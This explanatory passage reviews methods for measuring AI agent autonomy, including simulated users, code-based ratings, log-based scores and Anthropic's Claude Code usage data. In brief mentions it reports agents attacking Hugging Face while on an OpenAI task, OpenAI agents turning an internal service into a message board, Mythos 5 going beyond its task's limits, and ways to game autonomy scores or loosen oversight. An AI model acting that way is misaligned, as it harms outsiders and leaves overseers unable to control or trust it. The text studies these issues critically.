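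Wu and colleagues also gave the simulated user three different personalities while keeping the tasks, permissions and amount of involvement the same. GPT-4.1's success on coding tasks differed by 21.8 points across the three, more than the 13 points it gained by moving from working alone to an equal partnership. If human helpers vary as much, an agent's level could depend more on who helps it than on how it is designed.

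### Whether simulated users behave like people

Feng and colleagues allow an AI agent to play the helper, and testers will be inclined to use one because it costs less than a person. GPT-4.1 played the user in most of the *HAS-Bench* experiments, and it was also the judge. Researchers have since compared such AI stand-ins with people, mostly on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop.

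*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026, a different team from ADeLe's) reports the largest comparison. In it, 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

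The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to give all their details at once, while a person might say only that they needed help with a return. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and it hardly ever wrote a short message. People complained when the agent made mistakes, while the models often just tried another approach. When Zhou and colleagues told one model to behave more like the people in the study, some features of its behavior became closer to theirs, but its overall resemblance fell.

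A gap of that size would change the result of an assisted evaluation. If the agent in the invented example scored 84% when consulting a simulated helper, but 14 points lower when consulting people, its true score would be 70%. That is below the 80% pass mark, so the agent would drop from level 3 to level 2 or below.

Testers can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount, because it varies with the simulator, the task and the person. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then compared simulated customers with people in the United States on 18 of the tasks. With people, the agent succeeded 39% of the time on tasks where its success rate with simulated customers had been 60%, and 31% of the time on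 tasks where that rate had been zero.

Part of that last difference is probably an artefact of how the researchers chose the tasks. They picked tasks the agent had failed in all five attempts, and it might have succeeded at some of them on a sixth attempt with the same simulator. This doesn't apply to the tasks at 60%, where chance could have moved the results either way.

The simulated customers also predicted results less accurately for some groups of people, including speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 39.4% of the time with these speakers and 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English. An agent could therefore need more help from one group of users than from another, and a single certified level would not show this difference.

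Simulated users also break the rules of the test in ways that the score doesn't show. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes one that gives a phone number before the agent has asked for it, in a task meant to test whether the agent would ask. Others invent facts or end the conversation early. In an ordinary benchmark, these failures add error to the score. They are worse in an assisted evaluation, which measures the help itself, because a simulated user who volunteers answers makes an agent that never asks questions look as good as one that does.

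These studies are also limited because the people in them were playing customers with made-up problems, and customer service differs from supervising a coding agent. Zhou and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to coding. They did not test simulated approvers, which might have the opposite fault and reject too little, given how cooperative the simulated customers were.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. For an assisted evaluation, testers could run every round with a simulated helper and bring in people for the rounds that score just above and just below the pass mark. In the invented example, those are the rounds with approvals and with consultation, where a few points' difference would change the agent's level.

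## Three attempts to turn autonomy into a score

The assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose is labor-intensive because a person has to stand by and help. Other researchers have tried to score autonomy with less labor, using an agent's code, descriptions of what it does, or a log of the tasks it carries out.

### Scoring an agent from its code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, rate agents without running them. They read the orchestration code, which is the part of the scaffold that passes messages between the model, its tools and the user. They rate two attributes that concern the agent's impact and three that concern oversight:

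| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Impact: environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | The internet and the host computer |
| Oversight: orchestration | Steps fixed in advance | Flexible, up to a limit | No limit |
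| Oversight: human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Oversight: observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

They tried the method on AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents, where a few settings determine much of this. One setting controls whether an agent asks for human input always, never, or only when it is about to stop.

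Three researchers rated ten applications built on AutoGen and agreed on final ratings. Eight applications got the highest autonomy rating for actions, and seven got the highest for human involvement, a rating meant for agents that never consult the user. Composio consistently ran code outside the protective container, but most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings. This suggests that the makers of a framework could make many agents safer at once by choosing cautious defaults.

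Reading an agent's code takes little effort, and a program might eventually do it for thousands of open-source agents. It is also safe, because a reviewer who only reads files can't set off an attack on outsiders. Two tests of running agents led to such attacks in July 2026. A reviewer can also assess an agent before anyone decides how securely to run it.

The drawback is that the reviewer never sees the agent act. OpenAI's agents turned a shared internal service into a message board, and a review of their orchestration code would probably not have predicted that. Code also doesn't show whether users read the approval requests they receive. Some of an agent's instructions are also written in plain language rather than code. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) found that about one in seventeen of the shared instruction files they studied contains a line that loosens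 human oversight, such as an instruction to proceed without approval.

The two impact attributes mostly describe agency, since they concern what the agent's tools let it do. Stein (2026), who co-developed the method, has since distinguished agency from autonomy in *How are AI agents used?*, arguing that tools define an agent's "action space" while its autonomy depends on how somebody has configured it. On that view, only the oversight attributes measure autonomy, and because they are mostly settings, they measure how much autonomy people have granted the agent.

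### Scoring an agent when it is working and when it is idle

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) scores what a system does instead of how its developer built it. It rates a system on seven dimensions, each from 0 (inert) to 5 (sets and revises its own goals). At level 2 a system follows schedules or fixed rules, at level 3 it adapts to its situation, and at level 4 it initiates actions from its own internal state.

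Every dimension gets two scores, one for when the system is working for a user and one for when it is idle. To get an idle score of 4, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test by staying active after somebody removes every prompt, schedule and outside event that could trigger it. An agent that sends a digest every morning would fail. The test does allow a timer to wake the system, but only if nobody could predict from the timer's rule what the system will do next.

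Presgraves published scores for six systems in July 2026. These are the averages across the seven dimensions:

| System | Working | Idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi, a companion | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

The two columns show a difference that time horizons miss. Hermes Agent and Manus have the same working score on all seven dimensions, but Hermes Agent does much more between jobs because it runs a nightly cycle to improve itself. Claude Code does a lot during a task and almost nothing afterwards.

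But a low idle score doesn't make an agent safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were all working on a task that OpenAI had given them.

The averages also hide what a system can do. Claude Code's working scores add up to 16, and 16 divided by 7 is 2.29. An invented companion app can reach the same average in a very different way:

| Dimension | Claude Code | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive autonomy | 3 | 2 |
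| Temporal persistence | 1 | 4 |
| Environmental agency | 4 | 1 |
| Social agency | 1 | 4 |
| Creative agency | 2 | 3 |
| Self-awareness | 2 | 1 |
| Goal formation | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The companion remembers its user between conversations and sends the first message, but it can't open a file, while Claude Code can edit and delete them. A company deciding which of the two to allow on its servers would need the environmental scores and could ignore most of the others. Presgraves concedes that the averages are less informative than their two decimal places suggest, because nobody has shown that the levels are equally far apart or that the dimensions matter equally, and recommends reading the separate scores instead.

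The evidence behind the scores is thin. Presgraves assessed five of the six systems mainly from public documentation, supplemented by observed product behaviour, and calls those scores provisional. Presgraves developed the sixth system, Airi, and observed it over about eleven months of use. Airi scored highest by a wide margin. Presgraves discloses this conflict of interest in the paper and invites others to rescore the systems.

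### Counting who decides

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, calculate a score from what happens while an agent runs. Their framework, also from July 2026, is meant for supply chains, where an agent might turn a goal such as "keep costs low" into tasks such as checking stock and ordering more. For each task, they record whether the agent created it or received it from outside, and whether the agent consulted anybody before completing it. The score is:

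score = w₁ × (tasks the agent created ÷ all tasks) + w₂ × (1 − tasks with a consultation ÷ all tasks)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and each organisation chooses its own values for them. A score of 1 means that the agent created every task and consulted nobody.

Suppose two purchasing agents, a planner and an executor, each complete ten tasks. The planner creates eight of its tasks but consults a manager on six. The executor creates four but consults a manager on only two.

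| | Planner | Executor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks created | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share without consultation | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Score with w₁ = 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Score with w₁ = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With equal weights the agents tie, although the manager has far more control over the planner's decisions. Different weights can put either agent ahead. An organisation that keeps its weights fixed can still use the score to follow one agent over time, but it can't compare its agents with those of a company that chose different weights.

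Because the score comes from a log, it is the most direct of these measures of exercised autonomy, and it can change from one week to the next. It ignores the stakes of each decision, so consulting about a €10 order counts as much as consulting about a €10 million order. It also counts only consultations that the agent requests, so a manager who interrupts the agent 20 times a day has no effect on its score. *Defining AI Agents* lists a measure that would cover these interruptions, the human intervention rate, which is how often a supervisor has to step in.

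### Whether two raters would agree

Of the three methods, only code inspection has a published study of agreement between raters. The three researchers reached a Fleiss' kappa (similar to Cohen's kappa, but for more than two raters) of 0.64 before settling on final ratings. Agreement was highest on orchestration (0.67) and human involvement (0.65), followed by the environment (0.60), observability (0.47), and actions (0.30). It is hard to tell everything an agent can do from AutoGen's settings, because developers can add their own tools or a second framework.

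The kappa of 0.30 for actions is less bad than it looks. The final ratings put eight applications at the highest level and two in the middle. If each rater used the levels in those proportions, two raters would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean they agreed about 78% of the time. A more varied sample of applications would test the method better.

The human-involvement ratings are less consistent than their kappa suggests. Cihon and colleagues describe two applications, Dream Team and one based on GraphRAG, in which one sub-agent consults a person and the others don't. Their scoring rules give mixed arrangements a middle rating, but in the final table they rate Dream Team as higher autonomy and the GraphRAG application as lower.

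Agreement may also depend on which files the raters read. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 30 agents from their code and documentation. The ratings covered safety and reliability engineering, not autonomy, but the method is similar. When the models judged the same evidence twice, 27 of the 30 agents got the same level, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence changed.

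Presgraves says that agreement between raters on the Autonomous Agency Scale is unknown because one person did all the scoring. Raters seem likely to disagree. Claude Code got a 4 for environmental agency while working, mainly for handling files, running code and directing sub-agents. But level 4 requires that a system "proactively monitors its environment and acts upon it without task prompts", and Claude Code was working on a task that a user had set. Level 3, which is for choosing tools to suit a given task, fits better. A rater who gave it a 3 would lower the average to 2.14.

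Airi's idle scores depend even more on the rater. A timer wakes Airi regularly, but Presgraves argues that the timer only gives the system a chance to run, while its internal state determines what it does. The paper acknowledges that a rater who rejected this argument would cap the affected scores at 2. If all six of Airi's idle 4s were capped, its average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14, not far above Hermes Agent's.

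*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also used public information to assign Feng and colleagues' levels to 30 agents. It often gave a range, such as levels 2 to 4 for ChatGPT Agent, because the user's role depends on what the user asks for. A second person reviewed every entry, and the reviewers found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields. This low rate is limited evidence that the autonomy levels are reliable, because the fields covered everything from prices to safety tests, and people who check an existing answer tend to agree with it more than people who answer independently.

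Trumpler and colleagues report no study of whether raters agree. Two people who apply the formula to the same log will get the same score, so any disagreement would come earlier, over what counts as one task.

Raters can agree on autonomy levels when they have clear written evidence. In *SoK* (2026), a review of AI research on software vulnerabilities, two authors agreed on the level for 88% of the steps they both rated, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.83. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), raters sorted developers' written answers about how much autonomy they would accept from AI, and agreement was 0.93 on a measure similar to kappa. Neither result shows that raters would agree after watching an agent work. Papers in the field often omit chance-corrected measures of agreement, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) found none in 26 of the 55 papers it reviewed.

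### Whether the scores predict anything

No published study appears to test whether ratings from code predict how agents behave. Cihon and colleagues leave a comparison with running agents to future work. The study would be simple to design. Researchers could rate 50 agents from their code, give them all the same jobs, and count how often each takes a consequential action without asking. If agents with the highest oversight ratings asked as often as the others, the ratings would be of little use.

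The Autonomous Agency Scale has no validity study either. Presgraves developed it alongside the systems it was first meant to score, and warns that a high score may partly reflect how closely a system's design matches the scale's seven dimensions. The paper rightly calls the scale a descriptive framework rather than a validated instrument.

Trumpler and colleagues ran an experiment using the beer distribution game, a standard supply-chain simulation. A language model ran each of four companies, a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer. Each company paid for unsold stock and twice as much for late orders, and goods took at least four weeks to arrive. The researchers varied one company's instructions across five levels of autonomy, adapted from Feng and colleagues, while the other three stayed at level 3. They ran 240 games of ten simulated weeks.

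Autonomy scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97 and averaged 0.83, even though one company's agent was told to leave all decisions to its user in a fifth of the games. Trumpler and colleagues accept that this narrow range suggests limited sensitivity. Checking whether scores rose from level 1 to level 5 would test validity directly, but they report results by company rather than by level.

Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor (p = 0.028) and higher costs for the retailer (p = 0.018), with no clear relationship for the other two companies. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no relationship. When researchers run several tests, each p-value has to be smaller to count as significant. A common correction for four tests requires a value below 0.0125, and neither result meets it. A combined analysis found that autonomy became more costly towards the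 customer's end of the chain (p = 0.015), but the researchers ran it on the same data in which they had noticed the pattern.

A more basic problem is that the experiment's "user" was a simple program that approved every request, so consulting it could never improve a decision. Trumpler and colleagues suggest that companies near the customer may benefit from tighter human oversight, but no agent in the experiment received human advice. They also argue that autonomy and performance are separate properties, so the weak link with cost doesn't count against the score, and a strong link would not have shown that the score measures autonomy.

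### Changing the score without changing the agent

AutoGen's settings offer at least two ways to lower an autonomy rating based on an agent's code. An agent set to always consult a person can also have an automatic reply, which lets it continue after a delay if nobody answers. The published scoring rule gives this agent the lowest autonomy rating for human involvement, though it may run all night alone. The rule for orchestration gives a middle rating to any agent with a limit of more than one round and the highest rating to an agent with no limit. A developer could set the limit at a million rounds and get the middle rating for an agent that behaves the same as one with no limit. A careful human reviewer would notice both tricks, but an automated review that only searched for the settings would miss them.

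A developer can change its system's score on the Autonomous Agency Scale by changing the documentation. Presgraves gives each system the highest level that the evidence supports, so a company that publishes less will tend to get a lower score. Public documentation already has gaps. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of their 1,350 fields.

Raising an idle score may take only a small change to the scaffold. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that six ordinary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, each run in a continuous loop without a task, started projects of their own or began examining how they worked. Adding such a loop to a coding agent would change what the agent did overnight, and its developer might argue that it now passed the Idle-Gap Test. But the agent would ask for approval as often as before during its real work.

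Task counts are the easiest to manipulate, because an agent can divide the same work into more tasks. The executor had ten tasks, four of which it created itself, and it consulted twice on tasks it had received from outside. If it splits each of its own tasks into three, it has 18 tasks, 12 of them its own. With equal weights, its score rises from 0.60 to 0.78, although it places the same orders and asks the same questions. This can happen unintentionally if a new model writes longer to-do lists.

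In the beer game, the agents wrote those lists themselves, using one tool to create tasks and another to request consultations. They could also place an order without creating a task, and that decision would not appear in the score. Counting consultations per order or shipment would fix both problems, because splitting a task doesn't produce more orders. The simulation must already record every order and shipment to work out what each company owes.

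## Autonomy in use: Anthropic's study of Claude Code and its API

Trumpler and colleagues scored agents in simulated companies. In February 2026, Anthropic published a much larger study of exercised autonomy, based on two sources of data about how people had used its agents over the previous few months.

The first is Claude Code. Because Anthropic owns the product, it can follow a whole session and record when the agent starts, when it stops and who stopped it. However, people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software, so the results may not apply to other work.

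The second is Anthropic's API, which thousands of other companies use to build Claude into their products. Anthropic can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same job, so it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) and analysed each one separately. This sample covers many more kinds of agent, but it can't show how an agent's actions add up over a job. It also gives more weight to agents that work in many small steps. A coding agent that edits files 200 times counts 200 times as much as an agent that sends one invoice. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls, but the share of agents that write software may differ.

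### Turns, approvals and interruptions

A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes.

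People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Full auto-approval lets Claude Code take actions without the user approving each one first. The 40% figure is for people who had used Claude Code about 750 times.

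Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). In another 12%, it needed a password or some other form of access. Anthropic notes that Claude may still ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask at the right moment.

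People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing information or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In 7% of cases, they had enough help to continue on their own. An interruption, like a test driver's takeover, therefore doesn't prove that the system made a mistake.

In the API data, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and because complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

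### What a turn's length leaves out

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and doesn't check its work during the ten-minute turn. If the same model ran 2.5 times as fast, a speed-up that Anthropic already sells for one of its models, a similar request would take four minutes, assuming the agent spends all its time generating output. The turn would be 60% shorter, even though the programmer gave the same instructions and permissions and again checked nothing. Splitting a job among several sub-agents that work at once has a similar effect.

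Turns can also be long because the agent is waiting. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells analytics to software teams, looked at a small sample of very long Claude Code turns. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another only checked something every ten minutes.

New users can change the figures even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose people take a million turns in a month and 1,000 of them last more than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. The next month, the same people repeat those turns and newcomers add another million, all shorter than 45 minutes. The longest one in 1,000 is now 2,000 turns, half of them under 45 minutes, so the percentile falls. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests this as one possible reason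 the longest turns became shorter. Another is that people had returned from holiday and moved from hobby projects to more limited tasks at work.

OpenAI has tried a different measure for its coding agent, Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) adds up the time that all of a user's agents were active in a day. This avoids the problem with sub-agents, since work done in parallel counts in full. By June 2026, the most active 1% of users inside OpenAI regularly exceeded 60 agent-hours a day, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work*.

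But a person could reach 60 hours with six agents that each run for ten hours, or with 60 agents that each run for one. Each of the six agents works alone for much longer, but the person has far fewer to watch. Johnston and colleagues also count pauses of up to 30 minutes as active time, so an agent that waits 25 minutes for its user's approval adds 25 minutes to the total. The total is therefore a good measure of how much work people delegate, but not of how independently the agents do it.

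### Approvals and interruptions point in opposite directions

Experienced users of Claude Code auto-approve its actions about twice as often as newer users, which suggests they give it more autonomy, but they also interrupt it more often, which suggests they give it less. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how users supervise the agent. Newer users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions regardless of how they supervise the agent.

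To compare the two styles, one has to count refusals as well as interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Suppose that a newcomer and an experienced user each take 100 turns of ten actions, and that the newcomer has to approve every action:

| | Newcomer | Experienced user |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval | 1,000 | 0 |
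| Refusals, at 3% | 30 | 0 |
| Interruptions | 5 | 9 |
| Times the user stops the agent | 35 | 9 |

On this count the experienced user stops the agent about a quarter as often, although the interruption rate alone suggests closer supervision.

The newcomer's 970 approvals may not amount to much supervision either. An approval rate of 97% could mean that nearly all the commands were harmless or that people clicked without reading. To find out, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. Still, the decline fits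 Feng and colleagues' warning that people who receive many requests stop reading them.

Users pay more attention to plans than to individual actions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval and 3% of its requests to take individual actions. A measure that counts every approval equally would miss this difference. Some users also write their own exceptions to the approval requirement, which would be left out if only full auto-approval were counted. By June 2026, about half of those who run Claude Code from the command line had a rule letting it run certain shell commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

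On 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In auto mode, a separate AI check, rather than the user, decides whether each action goes ahead. Users who had chosen another default could keep it. Auto-approval rates from before and after the change are not directly comparable, because a later rise might only reflect people leaving the setting alone. The term "auto-approval" now also covers both sessions where nothing checks the agent's actions and sessions where a program does.

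### Supervision outside the session

A programmer might let an agent work alone for 40 minutes in the evening and read every line of its code the next morning. The session record would show a long turn with no human involvement. A colleague who approved 30 actions without reading them would appear to supervise more carefully.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, found that supervision begins when developers configure the agent and plan the job, and continues in later checks. Much of it happens before the first turn or after the last.

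*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind *HAS-Bench*) covers some of this hidden work through a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Checking an agent's code and checking its actions were largely separate habits. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving any trace in the code, so a careful code review the next morning might not reveal it. Only 20% of the developers kept logs of their agents' actions or audited them.

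Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy the developers granted in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Most of the variation was unexplained, and the respondents were volunteers describing their own habits. But if the finding holds more widely, a change in who uses an agent could alter its average autonomy more than a change in what they use it for. Growth in the user base would then be a serious problem for studies like Anthropic's.

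Measuring autonomy with surveys is also difficult. Wu and colleagues first asked about it using the five user roles from Feng and colleagues, but people in the pilot found the options slow and hard to interpret. The final survey therefore used a simple scale from close supervision to independent work.

### Autonomy scores from Claude

For the API data, Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy and risk of each tool call from 1 to 10. Low autonomy meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and high autonomy that it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. These are some of the groups:

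| What the agents were doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks on a computer system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Installing repairs in live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |

The scores usefully distinguish agents that act alone from agents that could do damage. The health checks, for instance, run unsupervised but threaten nobody. But Claude had no fixed criteria for each score, and Anthropic says the scores are better for comparing actions than for interpreting any one of them. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real, and many of the actions with the highest risk scores were probably safety tests.

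Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls and that 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions in the sample, were irreversible. Anthropic's staff checked its judgements about human involvement and found it nearly always right when it reported no person, but it sometimes reported one who wasn't there. This can happen when an agent moderates somebody's post, because the record contains human writing even though nobody is directing the agent. If Claude was wrong in one in ten of the cases where it reported a person, the true share with a person involved would be about 66%.

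Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits, which is right for involvement that Claude could have seen. But a customer's staff may later review the agent's work in a system Anthropic can't access, and such reviews would raise the true figure. The data don't show whether this undercount is larger than the overcount.

### Whether models could handle more autonomy

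Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It gives two main reasons. The longest turns grew steadily, without jumping at each new model, which suggests that something other than better models caused the growth. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks also doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

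The steady growth suggests that trust, habits and product improvements matter as well as the model, but it doesn't show that the old models could have worked alone for longer. People take up new models gradually, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, so even an improvement due entirely to the model might have looked smooth. Jellyfish Research did find a jump with Claude Opus 4.7. Its longest turns rose above 150 minutes soon after its release, before settling near 90, while those with Opus 4.6 had stayed between about 70 and 100.

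A simpler explanation for the internal figures is that the agent got better. Such an agent succeeds more often and needs less help, so both figures would improve even if people had always given it exactly as much autonomy as it could handle.

Anthropic also compares its longest turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours. Only one turn in 1,000 lasts longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because a time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, while turn length measures how long the agent runs.

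Given this warning, the comparison can't establish a gap. The horizon was 289 minutes, about seven times the length of a 42-minute turn. If the agent works seven times as fast as a person, the turn contains as much work as a task at the limit of its horizon. If it works ten times as fast, the turn contains seven hours of human work, which is beyond the horizon. METR says only that agents are typically several times faster than people, so the gap could be large, small or nonexistent.

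The median turn is much shorter, but that isn't evidence of unused ability either. Many requests are small, and an agent that answers a question in 45 seconds didn't need more autonomy. The agent would also fail half the time on tasks at the limit of its horizon, and few people would knowingly leave it alone with important work at that failure rate.

A comparison on the same scale would require estimating how long people would take to do the jobs they hand over. OpenAI has done this for Codex, and reports that by May 2026, 70.2% of users had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour by its estimates. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual users with a request estimated at more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. This suggests that any overhang has been shrinking, at least in the size of the jobs people are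 willing to hand over. But these figures count users who made even one large request, so we can infer little from them about the rest of those users' work. The estimates also don't show whether the agent finished the job or how often the user stepped in.

For a more direct test, researchers could copy the agent's working environment at a random sample of human interruptions, let the copy continue without help, and compare its results with those of the interrupted run. If the copy usually did just as well, people would be withholding autonomy that the agent could use. The test would also have to check what else the agent did. In the UK evaluation, Mythos 5 was skilled enough to work alone but did not stay within the limits of its task, and neither turn length nor time horizon would have recorded that.

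The overhang claim also suits Anthropic commercially, because it sells agents that are worth more to customers who leave them running. In the study, Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval for every action, and six months later it stopped asking most users for that approval by default. The advice may be sound, since the paid testers were poor at spotting a dangerous command. Anthropic was also open about weaknesses in its measures, including some that undermine its conclusion. But outsiders can't recheck the original records, and for privacy reasons even Anthropic's researchers can't read most of them.

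### Who makes the decisions

In June, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) added a measure of who makes the decisions, which doesn't depend on the agent's speed. Claude read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, listed the important decisions in each and attributed them to the user or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

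The share of decisions made by the agent shows differences in autonomy that turn length hides. One user writes a detailed specification that the agent spends three hours carrying out. Another types "make this page better" and accepts whatever the agent produces in two minutes. The first turn is 90 times as long, but the second user has left nearly all the planning to the agent. However, the share of decisions, like a task count, depends on how the rater divides them up, and choosing a database may count as much as naming a file.

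Anthropic also counted how many actions Claude took after each instruction. The average was around ten overall, about eight when the user kept control of execution, and 16 when Claude controlled the planning. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction in sessions with expert users, compared with five for novices. Even among similar kinds of work, each step up Anthropic's five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions.

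People who understand a problem may be able to safely hand over more of it. Consistent with this, sessions with novices succeeded less often. But Claude rated users' expertise from the same transcripts, partly by how precisely they gave directions and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. Precise directions also let an agent continue for longer without asking, so some of the link between expertise and autonomy may come from how Anthropic defined expertise. Computer records confirmed more than 90% of Claude's judgements that a session involved changing code, but there are no such records for checking its judgements about who made a decision.

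The June study left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. In these sessions, a program starts the agent and nobody takes part. Anthropic's February figures for turns, approvals and interruptions also cover only interactive sessions, and OpenAI excluded batch runs from its Codex totals. The best-known measures of autonomy in use therefore omit the cases where agents are probably most autonomous.

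### Checks by outsiders

The nearest thing to an independent replication comes from Stanford University. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had chosen to publish their work with coding agents. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. For those, the researchers calculated several of the same measures as Anthropic:

| Claude Code sessions | Anthropic | *SWE-chat* |
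|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile | About 42 to 45 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% to 9% | 3.5% to 5.2% |
| Who stops the agent more often | The agent, on complex tasks | The user |

In both datasets, most turns are very short and a few last most of an hour. Jellyfish Research found the same pattern, with a median of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Its method counts idle time and can't record turns as shorter than one minute, so its median is consistent with the median in either dataset.

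*SWE-chat* and Anthropic's study disagree about who stops the agent. In *SWE-chat*, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which Baumann and colleagues note is far less than Anthropic reported. Part of the gap may come from what each team counted. *SWE-chat* gives as its example of a clarification a call to a special tool for asking the user questions, so a question in the agent's ordinary reply might not count. Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping is broader and includes collecting test results. The programmers in *SWE-chat* may also differ from typical users. They are early adopters who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool. The data also leaves out sessions that people abandoned without saving any code.

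*SWE-chat* also found that users pushed back between turns after about 46% of their requests, for example by reporting that the code still didn't work. They interrupted the agent about a tenth as often. A user who waits 30 seconds for the agent to finish and then tells it to start again is supervising it closely, but Anthropic's interruption rate would not show this. The 46% is uncertain because an AI model labelled the messages, and it agreed with human experts on only 79 of 100 when deciding whether a message was pushback.

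Users also often interrupt just as the agent finishes planning. The command that ends planning and starts the work makes up 0.1% of tool calls in *SWE-chat*, but it was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns, about the same share as shell commands that handle files. Users also reject 39% of plans. Together, these findings suggest that supervising a few important choices may matter more than the total number of approvals.

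Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from the company's April and May 2026 data. The researchers chose their own questions and could publish results even if Anthropic disliked them. Claude answered each question for every conversation, and the researchers received only the totals, not the conversations themselves.

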